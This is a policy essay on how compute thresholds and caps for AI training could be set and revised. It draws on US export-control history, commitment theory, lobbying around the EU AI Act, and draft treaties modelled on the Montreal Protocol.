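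The record shows that a duty to give reasons had little force. Presidents sent incomplete reports, GAO criticized them, and the limits rose anyway. Congress kept the procedure (the House voted 217–207 in 2003 against repealing it) but is not known to have used it to stop an increase. Britain's climate budgets put more pressure on ministers because they have to respond to an independent committee's figure, while American presidents only had to explain limits they had chosen themselves.

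### How far the comparison goes

Several features of these controls have no close equivalent in the regulation of AI training. One is the role of foreign competition, which was the main argument for every increase. If a Japanese company could sell China the same computer, an American limit would cost American companies sales without protecting anyone. The EU's compute threshold for AI models works differently, because a foreign developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European one. Large models abroad are therefore not in themselves a reason to raise the threshold, though developers can still argue that the duties discourage them from entering the EU market.

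Clusters also made it possible to get around a limit on single machines. Splitting an AI training run among several computers, however, doesn't reduce its training compute, which includes the work of every chip. The nearest equivalent to this workaround for AI is to get more out of a smaller model through post-training or extra computation when the model is used.

Training compute for frontier AI also grows faster, so the American experience would be less tolerable for AI. Over the 49-month pause before the 2006 change, a quantity that doubles every year would grow about 17-fold, while frontier training compute, at fivefold annual growth, would grow about 700-fold.

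Finally, every change was an increase. Exporters who guessed wrong about the timing lost some sales, or waited for a license they would soon no longer have needed. A developer has more to fear from a reduction, and the record has no evidence about reductions.

### The case for tying the regulator's hands

Economists have a general argument against leaving such decisions to discretion, which applies even when officials are quick and well informed. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh each time than by committing to a rule. This is because people act on what they expect the government to do later, and the best policy changes once they have acted.

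One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to live there and announces that it will never build dams to protect houses. Once people build houses, dams become worth the money, and the government builds them. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement. A binding law against dams would have kept the plain empty.

Their main example is inflation, which they describe with a simple equation:

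u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive number. Once people have signed contracts based on low expected inflation, the government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than expected. But people who understand this will expect the higher inflation, so πᵉ rises to match π, and unemployment returns to u* while inflation stays higher.

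A regulator that sets a compute threshold faces a similar temptation. Suppose it promises to keep the threshold at 10^26, and a developer relies on that promise and spends a year preparing a run of 6 × 10^25. Once the model exists, the regulator could gain by lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25, because it would receive test results for a capable model and the developer could no longer respond by making the model smaller. Once developers expect this, they won't rely on the promise, and the regulator will gain nothing by breaking it. Some developers will prepare for duties that may never apply, and others will train smaller models to stay below a lower threshold that hasn't been announced.

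The export controls are a weak example of the flood plain problem. Companies did develop machines above the limit, and the government then raised the limit to fit them. But only about 6% of American high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 countries in 1996 and 1997, so manufacturers would have built these machines for other customers whatever they expected the president to do. Developers of frontier models have more reason to base their plans on what they expect the regulator to do next, since a threshold applies to the model itself rather than to a small share of its sales.

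### When the rule is wrong

The objection to a fixed rule is that it is only as good as its assumptions. In 1979, for example, the Federal Reserve began to base monetary policy on the growth of the money supply, which had until then moved fairly predictably with spending. That relationship broke down within a few years, and the Federal Reserve had largely abandoned the method by the end of 1982. The target would have been much harder to drop if Congress had written it into law.

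To estimate how a rule would have performed for computers, suppose that in January 1996 Congress had replaced the president's discretion with a schedule that raised the 7,000 limit by 1.5x a year, in line with growth in the speed of single chips.

| Date | Limit under the schedule (MTOPS) | Actual limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 28,000 | 7,000 |
| December 2000 | 51,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002, after the increase | 80,000 | 190,000 |
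| January 2006 | 404,000 | 190,000 |

For the first five years, exporters would almost certainly have preferred the schedule, because it would have spared them the long freeze and let them know the limit for any future date. People who worried about Chinese weapons programs would have liked it less, since it would have allowed exports of faster computers years earlier.

By the spring of 2006, the actual limit was equivalent to about 4.6 million MTOPS by the rough conversion above, eleven times what the schedule would have set. The schedule would have lagged because it followed the speed of chips, while builders were increasingly making computers faster by adding more chips. Congress would also have fixed the schedule in MTOPS, a unit that hardly anyone still defended.

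Discretionary adjustment eventually accounted for this change, about ten years after experts first pointed out the problem. That is a poor result, but a fixed schedule that could not be amended would never have accounted for it.

### What notice can restore

Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could change its economic rules but have the changes take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. The delay removes most of the temptation to take advantage of decisions people have already made, because a new rule then applies to decisions they haven't yet made.

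The same approach would help a developer that plans a training run a year ahead. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and in January 2028 the developer begins preparing for a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP that will last from January to April 2029. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25 in March 2029 with immediate effect, the developer becomes subject to duties after it has spent most of the run's budget.

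A transition rule could apply the threshold in force on the day training starts to the whole run. The reduction would then not affect the developer in the example, because it came two months after training started. Developers would also need less notice, because they would have to foresee the threshold only over the 3 to 12 months of planning, rather than the current 5 to 18 months of planning and training.

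A 12-month notice period for reductions would cover even the longest planning period, so a developer would know from the day it began to prepare whether a reduction would affect it. However, if efficiency triples every year, a threshold meant to track a fixed capability would be three times too high by the time a reduction took effect. Six months' notice would lower this to a factor of 1.7, but developers with the longest planning periods could then face a reduction announced after they had begun to prepare. The longer period is acceptable if the regulator has another way to deal with a dangerous model in the meantime, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models.

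A start-date rule needs safeguards against abuse. Developers would hurry to begin runs before a lower threshold applied, perhaps with a token amount of computation, and could then keep adding to them. The law could count a run as started only after it had used, say, 5% of its planned compute, and could end its exemption from the lower threshold after nine months, since longer runs are probably uneconomic.

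Developers need much less notice of threshold increases, because these remove duties. The American act of 1997 delayed increases because Congress wanted to protect national security rather than exporters' plans. A law on AI could require a year's notice before a reduction and a wait of about 60 days before an increase, during which outsiders could check the regulator's evidence.

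## Which arrangement is easiest for interested parties to bend?

An agency is probably easiest to bend if it can change the threshold, or leave it alone, without a deadline or a duty to explain. Companies can lobby over every revision, and outsiders can't easily tell a favor to industry from an ordinary delay. A formula gives companies fewer chances to lobby, although the first chance, when the formula is written, matters more. No compute threshold is known to have moved because of regulatory capture, so this ranking is based mostly on incentives and on evidence from AI policy in general.

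### When does influence become capture?

Definitions of regulatory capture vary a lot. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. On that definition, a company that talks a regulator out of an obvious mistake has captured the regulator. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which capture occurs only when industry influence on policymakers produces an outcome that goes against the public interest. The narrower definition works better for thresholds, because almost any change to them will please some company.

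The oldest theory, from the economist George Stigler in 1971, is that established companies seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later work also covers companies that weaken rules or their enforcement. Both are plausible for a compute threshold, and the same company might want either. Suppose three developers trained their largest models with 5 × 10^26, 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold | Leader | Follower | Small developer |
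|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Duties | Duties | Duties |
| 10^25 | Duties | Duties | None |
| 10^26 | Duties | None | None |
| 10^27 | None | None | None |

If each developer wants to avoid duties and wants its rivals to have them, the small developer prefers a threshold of 10^25 and the follower prefers 10^26. The leader can gain from 10^27, which exempts it, or from 10^24, which puts duties on every developer that might catch up. Its worst result is 10^26, where it alone has duties.

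How much a leading company gains from a low threshold depends on how much the duties cost relative to training. Suppose they cost $1 million per model. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $0.7 million, so the duties would more than double the total. They would add about 1.4% to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when training runs cost a billion dollars. That is right for a threshold near the frontier, but much less so if the threshold has stayed fixed for years while cheaper chips brought small companies over it.

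*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts the Stigler story, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from many other groups whose business AI threatens, including universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies. These groups would presumably want the duties to cover more AI developers, regardless of the models' actual risk.

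### What 17 interviews found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, but four interviews were with people in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

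Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. Most also thought US policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured at the time.

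One European researcher said that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by raising compute thresholds so that fewer models counted as advanced. This is evidence that the number was a target while the Act was still a draft, but it comes from a single interview and a press report. The counts reflect what experts noticed and don't measure what worked. The sample wasn't random, and the interviews took place before any of the relevant rules were in force.

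Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic view in a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which analyzed news articles published around large AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a good source on public campaigns but a poor one on arguments over how to count operations, which few reporters follow.

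### What companies and governments asked for

The clearest request by a single company is in Germany's public lobby register. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* names no author, but the register's entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2026), attributes it to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The company sent it to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025. Much of the text answers a question from the Commission's spring consultation on its guidelines, so Microsoft seems to have given the ministry arguments it had prepared for the Commission.

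Microsoft asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August. It argued that 10^25 covered models less capable than those legislators had meant to include. The request came 40 days before the August date, so to meet it, Parliament and the Council would both have had to waive most of the three months they have to object.

Microsoft's other requests would have reduced coverage without changing the threshold. One was to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation would exceed the 10^25 threshold only if both counted. Microsoft's practical argument was that developers often use only part of a synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind that part. A regulator could address this problem by accepting estimates, which Microsoft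 also requested.

Microsoft also wanted capability tests as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. This favors providers, because they can pick whichever test exempts them. Microsoft proposed that a modified version of a systemic-risk model should count as no more capable than the original if it scored no higher in a majority of relevant benchmark categories, and it suggested six categories. A modified model could then improve at autonomous action and software engineering, which are among the abilities that worry regulators most, and still pass by staying level in the other four.

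Trade associations and companies have asked for relief in other ways. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025) proposed exempting general-purpose models already on the market until their developers changed them significantly. That would help companies with existing models but not a newcomer that released a similar one later. A month later, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including duties for general-purpose models. A pause spares both leading developers and their followers, so a broad coalition can support it more easily than any particular threshold.

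CCIA, a lobby group for large companies, called the threshold outdated in November 2025. Two months later, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) didn't mention the threshold, but it does show how the group views discretion. The proposed Omnibus would have let the Commission bring forward the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, and CCIA wanted fixed dates instead because the mechanism created legal uncertainty. Yet it had complained that the Commission hadn't acted on the threshold, where action would probably have removed duties. CCIA also opposed limiting simpler rules to smaller companies, arguing that a provider's size doesn't determine the risk of its system.

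Nobody asked for a lower threshold in these submissions. This fits the interviewees' fear of weak regulation better than it fits Stigler's theory, although a company satisfied with 10^25 had no reason to make a submission.

### How the pressure differs

When an agency sets the threshold, companies can lobby it continuously. Reviews twice a year give them 20 chances per decade to press for a change, and those with permanent policy staff can use all of them. They can also lobby over the rules for counting compute and over individual designations. Each success is small, and the next review can reverse it. Stalling leaves no decision to reverse, so a company that likes the current threshold can keep it in place by raising doubts about every proposed replacement.

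American research on business influence through public comments is mixed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and analyzed the 2,664 left after removing short submissions and mass campaigns. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But citation counts are the wrong measure when the best evidence is a company's unpublished plan for its next training run. Tran and colleagues also describe earlier research in which well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

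Much of the contact between interested parties and officials happens outside public comments. Wei and colleagues cite a campaign group's figure that 77% of the registered meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

A formula moves most of the lobbying to the drafting stage. Suppose lawmakers plan to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest (k = 1), and a company persuades them to reduce that to a factor of about three (k = 0.5). Few voters would notice the change, but in Kumar and Manning's forecast it cuts the median number of new models covered each year from 15 to 7, and the number stays there until lawmakers amend the law. The company can't be sure it will benefit, though, because a company that trails today may lead in five years. This makes lobbying over a long-lived formula less attractive than lobbying over next year's number.

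Once a formula is set, interested parties can still influence the data it uses. Under a frontier-relative threshold, a leader that hides its largest run keeps the threshold low for its rivals, and a follower gains if officials accept a high estimate of the leader's compute. Audited declarations would remove most of these opportunities. Interested parties can also ask the legislature to suspend the formula, but that at least happens in public.

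Companies can influence who sits on an expert body and what its members know. Some panel members have ties to developers, but companies can also gain influence without outright conflicts of interest. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies can support researchers who already agree with them. Others described ways of doing this, such as advisory boards, endowed professorships and paid relief from teaching. Academics also depend on companies for the computing power to study large models. DIGITALEUROPE asked for an Industry Advisory Council, which would have let businesses advise separately, without having to win seats on the scientific panel.

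A legislature is the most visible of the four but also the easiest place to hide a bargain, because members vote on many provisions at once. California's legislators removed the power to update SB 53's threshold in the same amendments that cut penalties and audits. In Europe, two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently named Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the founders of Mistral, a French AI company, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Legislatures rarely revisit a threshold, so a company has few chances to change it, but a change can last for years.

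In early 2024, none of the interviewees thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulation, meaning who decides and how. The California amendments and the two trade associations' requests suggest this has changed.

### Telling capture from correction

A threshold that is out of date needs changing, and somebody will profit when it changes. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't establish capture. Four questions help to separate the cases:

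1. Did the decision-maker publish reasons that others can check?
2. Does the change fit the purpose stated in the law?
3. Which developers does it newly exempt or newly cover?
4. Did experts with no stake in the result ask for the same change?

No single answer is decisive. American presidents justified their computer export limits badly, but some of the increases were probably right. The worst combination is a narrow group of winners and no reason that explains the exact number. If a regulator raised a threshold from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 just after one company had trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25, it would need a very good explanation. The same questions apply to a decision to keep the threshold unchanged, where the winners are those who benefit from the old number.

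France and Germany's requests to the Commission are a good test case. Neither government published its reasons. The French paper became public because MLex obtained it, and Germany's position is known only from Bertuzzi's report that both governments wanted to ease burdens on local firms. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to reflect the state of the art, which does not depend on where a developer is based.

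The change fits the law better than that reason does, at least if the threshold is meant to follow the frontier. Carey points out that "systemic risk" is a flexible legal category, and when a law's purpose is that vague, almost any change can pass the second question.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have lifted the presumption of systemic risk from American models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as well as from European ones. But OpenAI and its closest rivals were moving on to larger models that would still have been subject to the duties. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at roughly 2 × 10^25, so the same change might have freed Mistral completely. Bertuzzi and Comte report that France's economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral, and that the same French paper included a request for stricter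 competition rules across the AI industry to ensure a level playing field with large foreign companies. Germany's interest is harder to identify, since no German developer is publicly known to have trained a model above 10^25.

There was some independent support. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 for reasons unrelated to European industry, while Bengio and other experts supported a revision but not necessarily a higher number. Agreement on 10^26 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the American threshold had already made that figure familiar.

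On balance, raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025 would have been a correction that also suited France. It would have been much more suspicious if the Commission had given no reasons or had exempted only European developers. Microsoft's request for the same number is defensible on similar grounds, and its reasons were public. Its optional capability test is harder to defend, because the provider would choose the test and Erben and colleagues didn't propose anything like it.

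### Which safeguards would help?

Published reasons matter most when an agency decides, but only if they are specific. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments to protect a rule in court. It would be better to require the agency to publish, alongside the draft, a list of the models that a new threshold would add or remove, with their developers. Where a model's compute is secret, the agency could give the number of models instead.

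Open data helps more with formulas and expert bodies, since both depend on estimates. The Commission could publish how many notified models fall into each compute range, such as 1 to 2 × 10^25 and 2 to 5 × 10^25. Outsiders could then work out how many models any proposed threshold would exempt. They would not learn a particular company's figure unless a range contained very few models.

Lobby registers are inexpensive and evidently useful, since Germany's register made it possible to identify Microsoft's request. Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2026) also lists eight lobbyists and reports lobbying spending of about €1.66 million across all subjects in the year to June 2025. The information on trade associations is less complete. Microsoft belongs to Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Bitkom's entry on the details of the AI Act, Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung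 des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026), describes work on the guidelines but lists no written submission. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much to restrain industry influence.

Treating requests to raise and to lower the threshold equally is less common and probably more valuable. Companies have money at stake in an increase, while the many people who would benefit from a reduction are mostly unaware of the issue. A regulator could accept both kinds of request on the same form, require the same evidence and answer both publicly within, say, 90 days. It could still give developers longer notice of a reduction, since the length of notice doesn't affect which request is better supported.

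Limits on moving between regulator and industry are the hardest to get right. The EU normally bars its senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for 12 months after they leave, but that rule doesn't cover former national ministers such as Cédric O. Interviewees disagreed about how serious a problem such moves were. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Under a long ban, the regulator would therefore lose some of the people best able to check a company's figures and depend even more on what companies choose to disclose. With a shorter ban that covers only work on the threshold and on the former official's own cases, it would lose fewer of them.

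## Does the answer change when the threshold is a cap on training?

Yes, mainly because a cap becomes less effective if nobody updates it. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the permitted compute, so a cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP prevents less and less of what its drafters wanted to prevent. A threshold that only triggers legal requirements becomes more burdensome instead, because if it stays at 10^26 FLOP for years, it covers more models every year.

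Mistakes also do more harm under a cap, since an outdated cap forbids harmless work or allows capabilities it was meant to prevent. If a threshold only triggers scrutiny, the closer look at each model that Heim and Koessler recommend can make up for a badly placed number, but that isn't possible with a cap because nobody may train a model above it.

The technical argument about which way to move the threshold is simpler for a cap, because better algorithms are never a reason to raise one. A cap exists to keep everyone below some level of capability. If a university group can now exceed that level with 10^24 FLOP, then a cap of 10^24 is too high, even for that group. The pressure to raise a cap is commercial, because companies want to use the chips they have bought and their customers want better models.

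A cap can't be set relative to the frontier either. If it were a tenth of the past year's largest run, nobody could legally train anything bigger than that, so the next year's cap would be at most a hundredth of the original run. Using the largest run of all time would stop the collapse, but then the cap would rise only if somebody illegally trained a record-breaking model, which would reward breaking the law.

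### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose governments agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP at the start. A capability that first took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, comes within the cap once g^t reaches 20:

t = ln 20 / ln g

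That takes about 2.7 years if efficiency triples every year, and 1.7 years if it improves sixfold.

| Years after the cap begins | Equivalent of a run at the cap, 3x a year | Equivalent of a run at the cap, 6x a year | Cap that would hold capability constant, 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
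| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Continuing to lower the cap, as the last column suggests, works only while inspectors can find the computers able to break it. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. It would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes cheating impractical. But if the cap had to fall to 5 × 10^22, as it would after 2.7 years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could reach it in about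 five weeks.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into more efficient training as well, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the United States and China would interview researchers to check that nobody was working on forbidden methods. They worry more about a sudden jump in efficiency than about steady progress, which officials would see coming. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

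One objection is that a cap would slow this progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Some methods can be shown to work only in very large runs, which a cap would rule out. Investors might also pay for less research if companies couldn't sell much stronger models. If the cap cut the annual gain from 3x to 1.7x, the twentyfold improvement would take about five and a half years.

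However, a cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. A company with enough chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP could instead carry out ten thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP. It would have a strong reason to, because better methods would be the only legal route to a better model. Existing AI models may also speed up the search for those methods. Scher and colleagues warn that a model able to automate much of AI research could find algorithms that make up for hardware limits. Nobody has tried a cap, so there is no direct evidence of its net effect. It seems safest to assume that a cap would slow progress somewhat, so officials would still have to lower it, but could do so less often.

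### Who could move the number in the existing drafts

No government is known to have adopted a cap. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit the size of training runs. The best sources on rules for changing a cap are draft treaties and essays.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with three linked thresholds. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for existing models, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General would propose changes to the thresholds, and either country could veto them.

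If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and each member could again veto approval. The emergency power covers increases as well as reductions, although a delay in raising a cap seems unlikely to endanger security. The technical body could gather evidence by testing models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. It would also watch for new prompting techniques that draw more capability from old models.

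According to Scher and colleagues, the need for consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. A veto can block a formal increase in the cap, but it can also block a reduction. If the Director-General lowered the cap after a breakthrough and one of the two countries objected, the old cap would return on the 31st day. Because methods keep improving, an unchanged cap would allow more capable models over time, so a deadlock would favor the country that wanted looser limits.

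*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another draft linked to the same institute, replaces the veto with a vote. It was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same cap and the same 30-day emergency power. The 15 members of its Executive Council would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If they couldn't agree within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting would decide, which means eight votes at full attendance and as few as six if only the required ten members attended.

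Neither the United States nor China could block a reduction under this draft, which makes reductions faster but probably makes the draft much harder for them to accept. Oddly, exempting a particular activity from the cap, such as developing medical technology, requires two-thirds of the Council, while raising the cap for everyone requires only a simple majority once the Director-General has proposed it. Eight governments could therefore be enough to raise the cap but too few to grant an exemption.

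In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher starting cap of 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would not have stopped any known training run when he chose it. His chapter *How to not build AGI* adds a limit of 10^20 operations per second on a model in use, which partly addresses the problem of small models becoming more capable by computing for longer. He calls both limits "adjustable as appropriate" and accepts that better algorithms may require a lower cap or make caps largely irrelevant.

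The essay's *Appendixes* propose that a new international agency agree on the limits in discussion with member countries, where the limits would then have legal force. The agency could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms. It could raise one if this were safe and advisable, which Aguirre suggests would take something like provable safety guarantees. He doesn't specify a vote, so the outcome would depend heavily on how the agency made decisions.

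| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Who may lower it | Director-General for 30 days, then the Council | Director-General for 30 days, then the Council | International agency |
| Who may raise it | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes | Council, on the Director-General's proposal | International agency |
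| Vote | US and Chinese agreement | Simple majority of up to 15 | Not specified |
| Evidence | Tests of models trained within the limits | A security risk, for emergency changes | Better algorithms to lower it, near-proof of safety to raise it |

Aguirre also describes hardware that could enforce a voting rule. Chips would perform only a licensed amount of computation and then stop until they received a new electronic signature. The designers could require signatures from several authorities, for example three out of five. A deadlock would stop the chips, whereas under Scher and colleagues' voting rule a deadlock leaves the old cap in force. Such hardware would make a cap much harder to evade but would also give whoever controlled the signatures power over a large part of the economy.

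### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Treaties are usually slow to change. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. A better precedent for an adjustable limit is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Effective Altruism Forum writer alexbaxter1 suggests it as a model for a cap on training runs.

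The Protocol separates adjustments, which tighten or otherwise revise the limits on chemicals it already covers, from amendments, which can add new chemicals. An adjustment works as follows:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The member countries must review their limits in light of such assessments at least every four years.
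2. A country proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The countries try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the official notification. No country has to ratify it.

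At a meeting in Copenhagen on 25 November 1992, governments used this procedure to bring forward the end of production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop producing them by 1996 instead of 2000, except for essential uses. The adjustment took effect on 23 September 1993. At the same meeting, governments adopted an amendment that added other chemicals. The amendment took effect in June 1994, after enough countries had ratified it, and at first it bound only those countries.

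An AI treaty could copy this division. Governments would ratify the cap and the method for changing it, and later reductions would bind them without further ratification. Adding a new kind of limit, such as one on the computation used to run a model, would still need an amendment. Countries would know before signing how much control they were giving up.

The timetable would need to be much shorter. If efficiency tripled annually, a cap would become three times too loose during the two six-month periods alone, and 81 times too loose in the four years that can pass between reviews. An AI treaty would probably need yearly assessments and an emergency reduction that lasted until the ordinary procedure had finished. Scher and colleagues' 30 days would be far too short to cover that procedure.

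The Protocol also had an advantage that a compute cap lacks. Chemical companies could develop substitutes that did much less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs, and some stood to profit from a faster ban. The nearest substitute for a large training run is a smaller, more efficient one, which is just as dangerous if it produces an equally capable model. The procedure is worth copying, but its success with CFCs is only weak evidence that governments would use it as readily for AI.

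### Quick to lower, hard to raise

Aguirre's proposal makes the cap somewhat harder to raise than to lower, because it requires much stronger evidence for an increase. Voting rules could do the same. In a council of 15 governments, for example, lowering the cap immediately might take six votes, while raising it might take 12.

The main argument for this is that some mistakes can't be undone. A cap that is too low delays companies and the useful products they would have released, but a later vote can let the work go ahead. If the cap is too high and somebody trains a dangerous model, lowering it afterwards doesn't delete the model. Aguirre adds that the developer would be under enormous pressure to use a system it had paid for, and that others would be tempted to steal it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe in use, governments have to police how people run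 it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive controls.

Unequal rules can also offset companies' stronger lobbying for increases. A comment on the forum post *on the gladstone report* predicts that regulators will almost never lower a compute threshold. The commenter would therefore start well below the level that current algorithms seem to justify, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. This would reduce the need for later cuts, but it would restrict today's developers because of algorithms that don't exist yet, and would be very hard to defend to a public that already used models of that size.

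The first argument against unequal rules is that the initial threshold may be wrong. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses that need further study. If it takes 12 of 15 votes to raise a cap, any four governments can keep a bad guess in force, and they may have selfish reasons to do so. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the agreement they propose would let people keep using existing models. A country whose companies owned the best of these would gain from a cap that stopped its rivals from catching up. Most, but not all, commercial pressure on a cap therefore comes from companies that want it raised.

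Making the cap easy to lower has its own dangers. Six governments could stop a competitor's project for reasons unrelated to safety, and nine others couldn't reverse the decision on their own. If this happened a few times, temporary coalitions could push the cap down to a level that hardly anyone supported. Scher and colleagues warn more generally that overzealous officials might impose restrictions with little or no benefit. A government that saw no lawful way to raise the cap might also leave the agreement or cheat, and a secret project above the cap is worse for safety than a modest legal increase.

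Expiry dates can limit the damage. For example, a small group could lower the cap for six months, and the reduction would then end unless an ordinary majority confirmed it. This would leave enough time to test the evidence without letting six governments change the rule permanently. An increase would still need a large majority. Two countries with vetoes couldn't use this, because any vote between them is either unanimous or tied. They could instead agree that an emergency reduction stays in force until both want to end it, but each would have to trust the Director-General a great deal.

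An unequal voting rule also doesn't stop a cap from loosening without a vote. If efficiency triples while the council fails to meet, the effect is the same as tripling the cap. The law could counter this by lowering the cap by a fixed factor each year unless a majority votes to hold it. If progress were slower than expected, the cap would become too strict, but the affected companies would have a strong incentive to bring evidence of this to the council. Few people have the same incentive when a cap becomes too loose.

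### Steps agreed in advance

Governments could also decide beforehand what would justify raising the cap. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including several years of success in solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts on methods that would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These are conditions for ending the agreement's restrictions more than for adjusting the cap, and they leave plenty of room for dispute over, for example, how many years of success would be enough and how many dissenting experts would prevent a consensus.

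A step for a particular cap would have to be more exact. A treaty might raise the cap from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP once independent testers have examined every model trained near the cap over the previous year and found none of the listed dangerous abilities. Developers would know what they had to demonstrate, which would give them a reason to invest in safety research. Governments would also choose the conditions before knowing which company would benefit first, so it would be harder to write them to favor a particular company.

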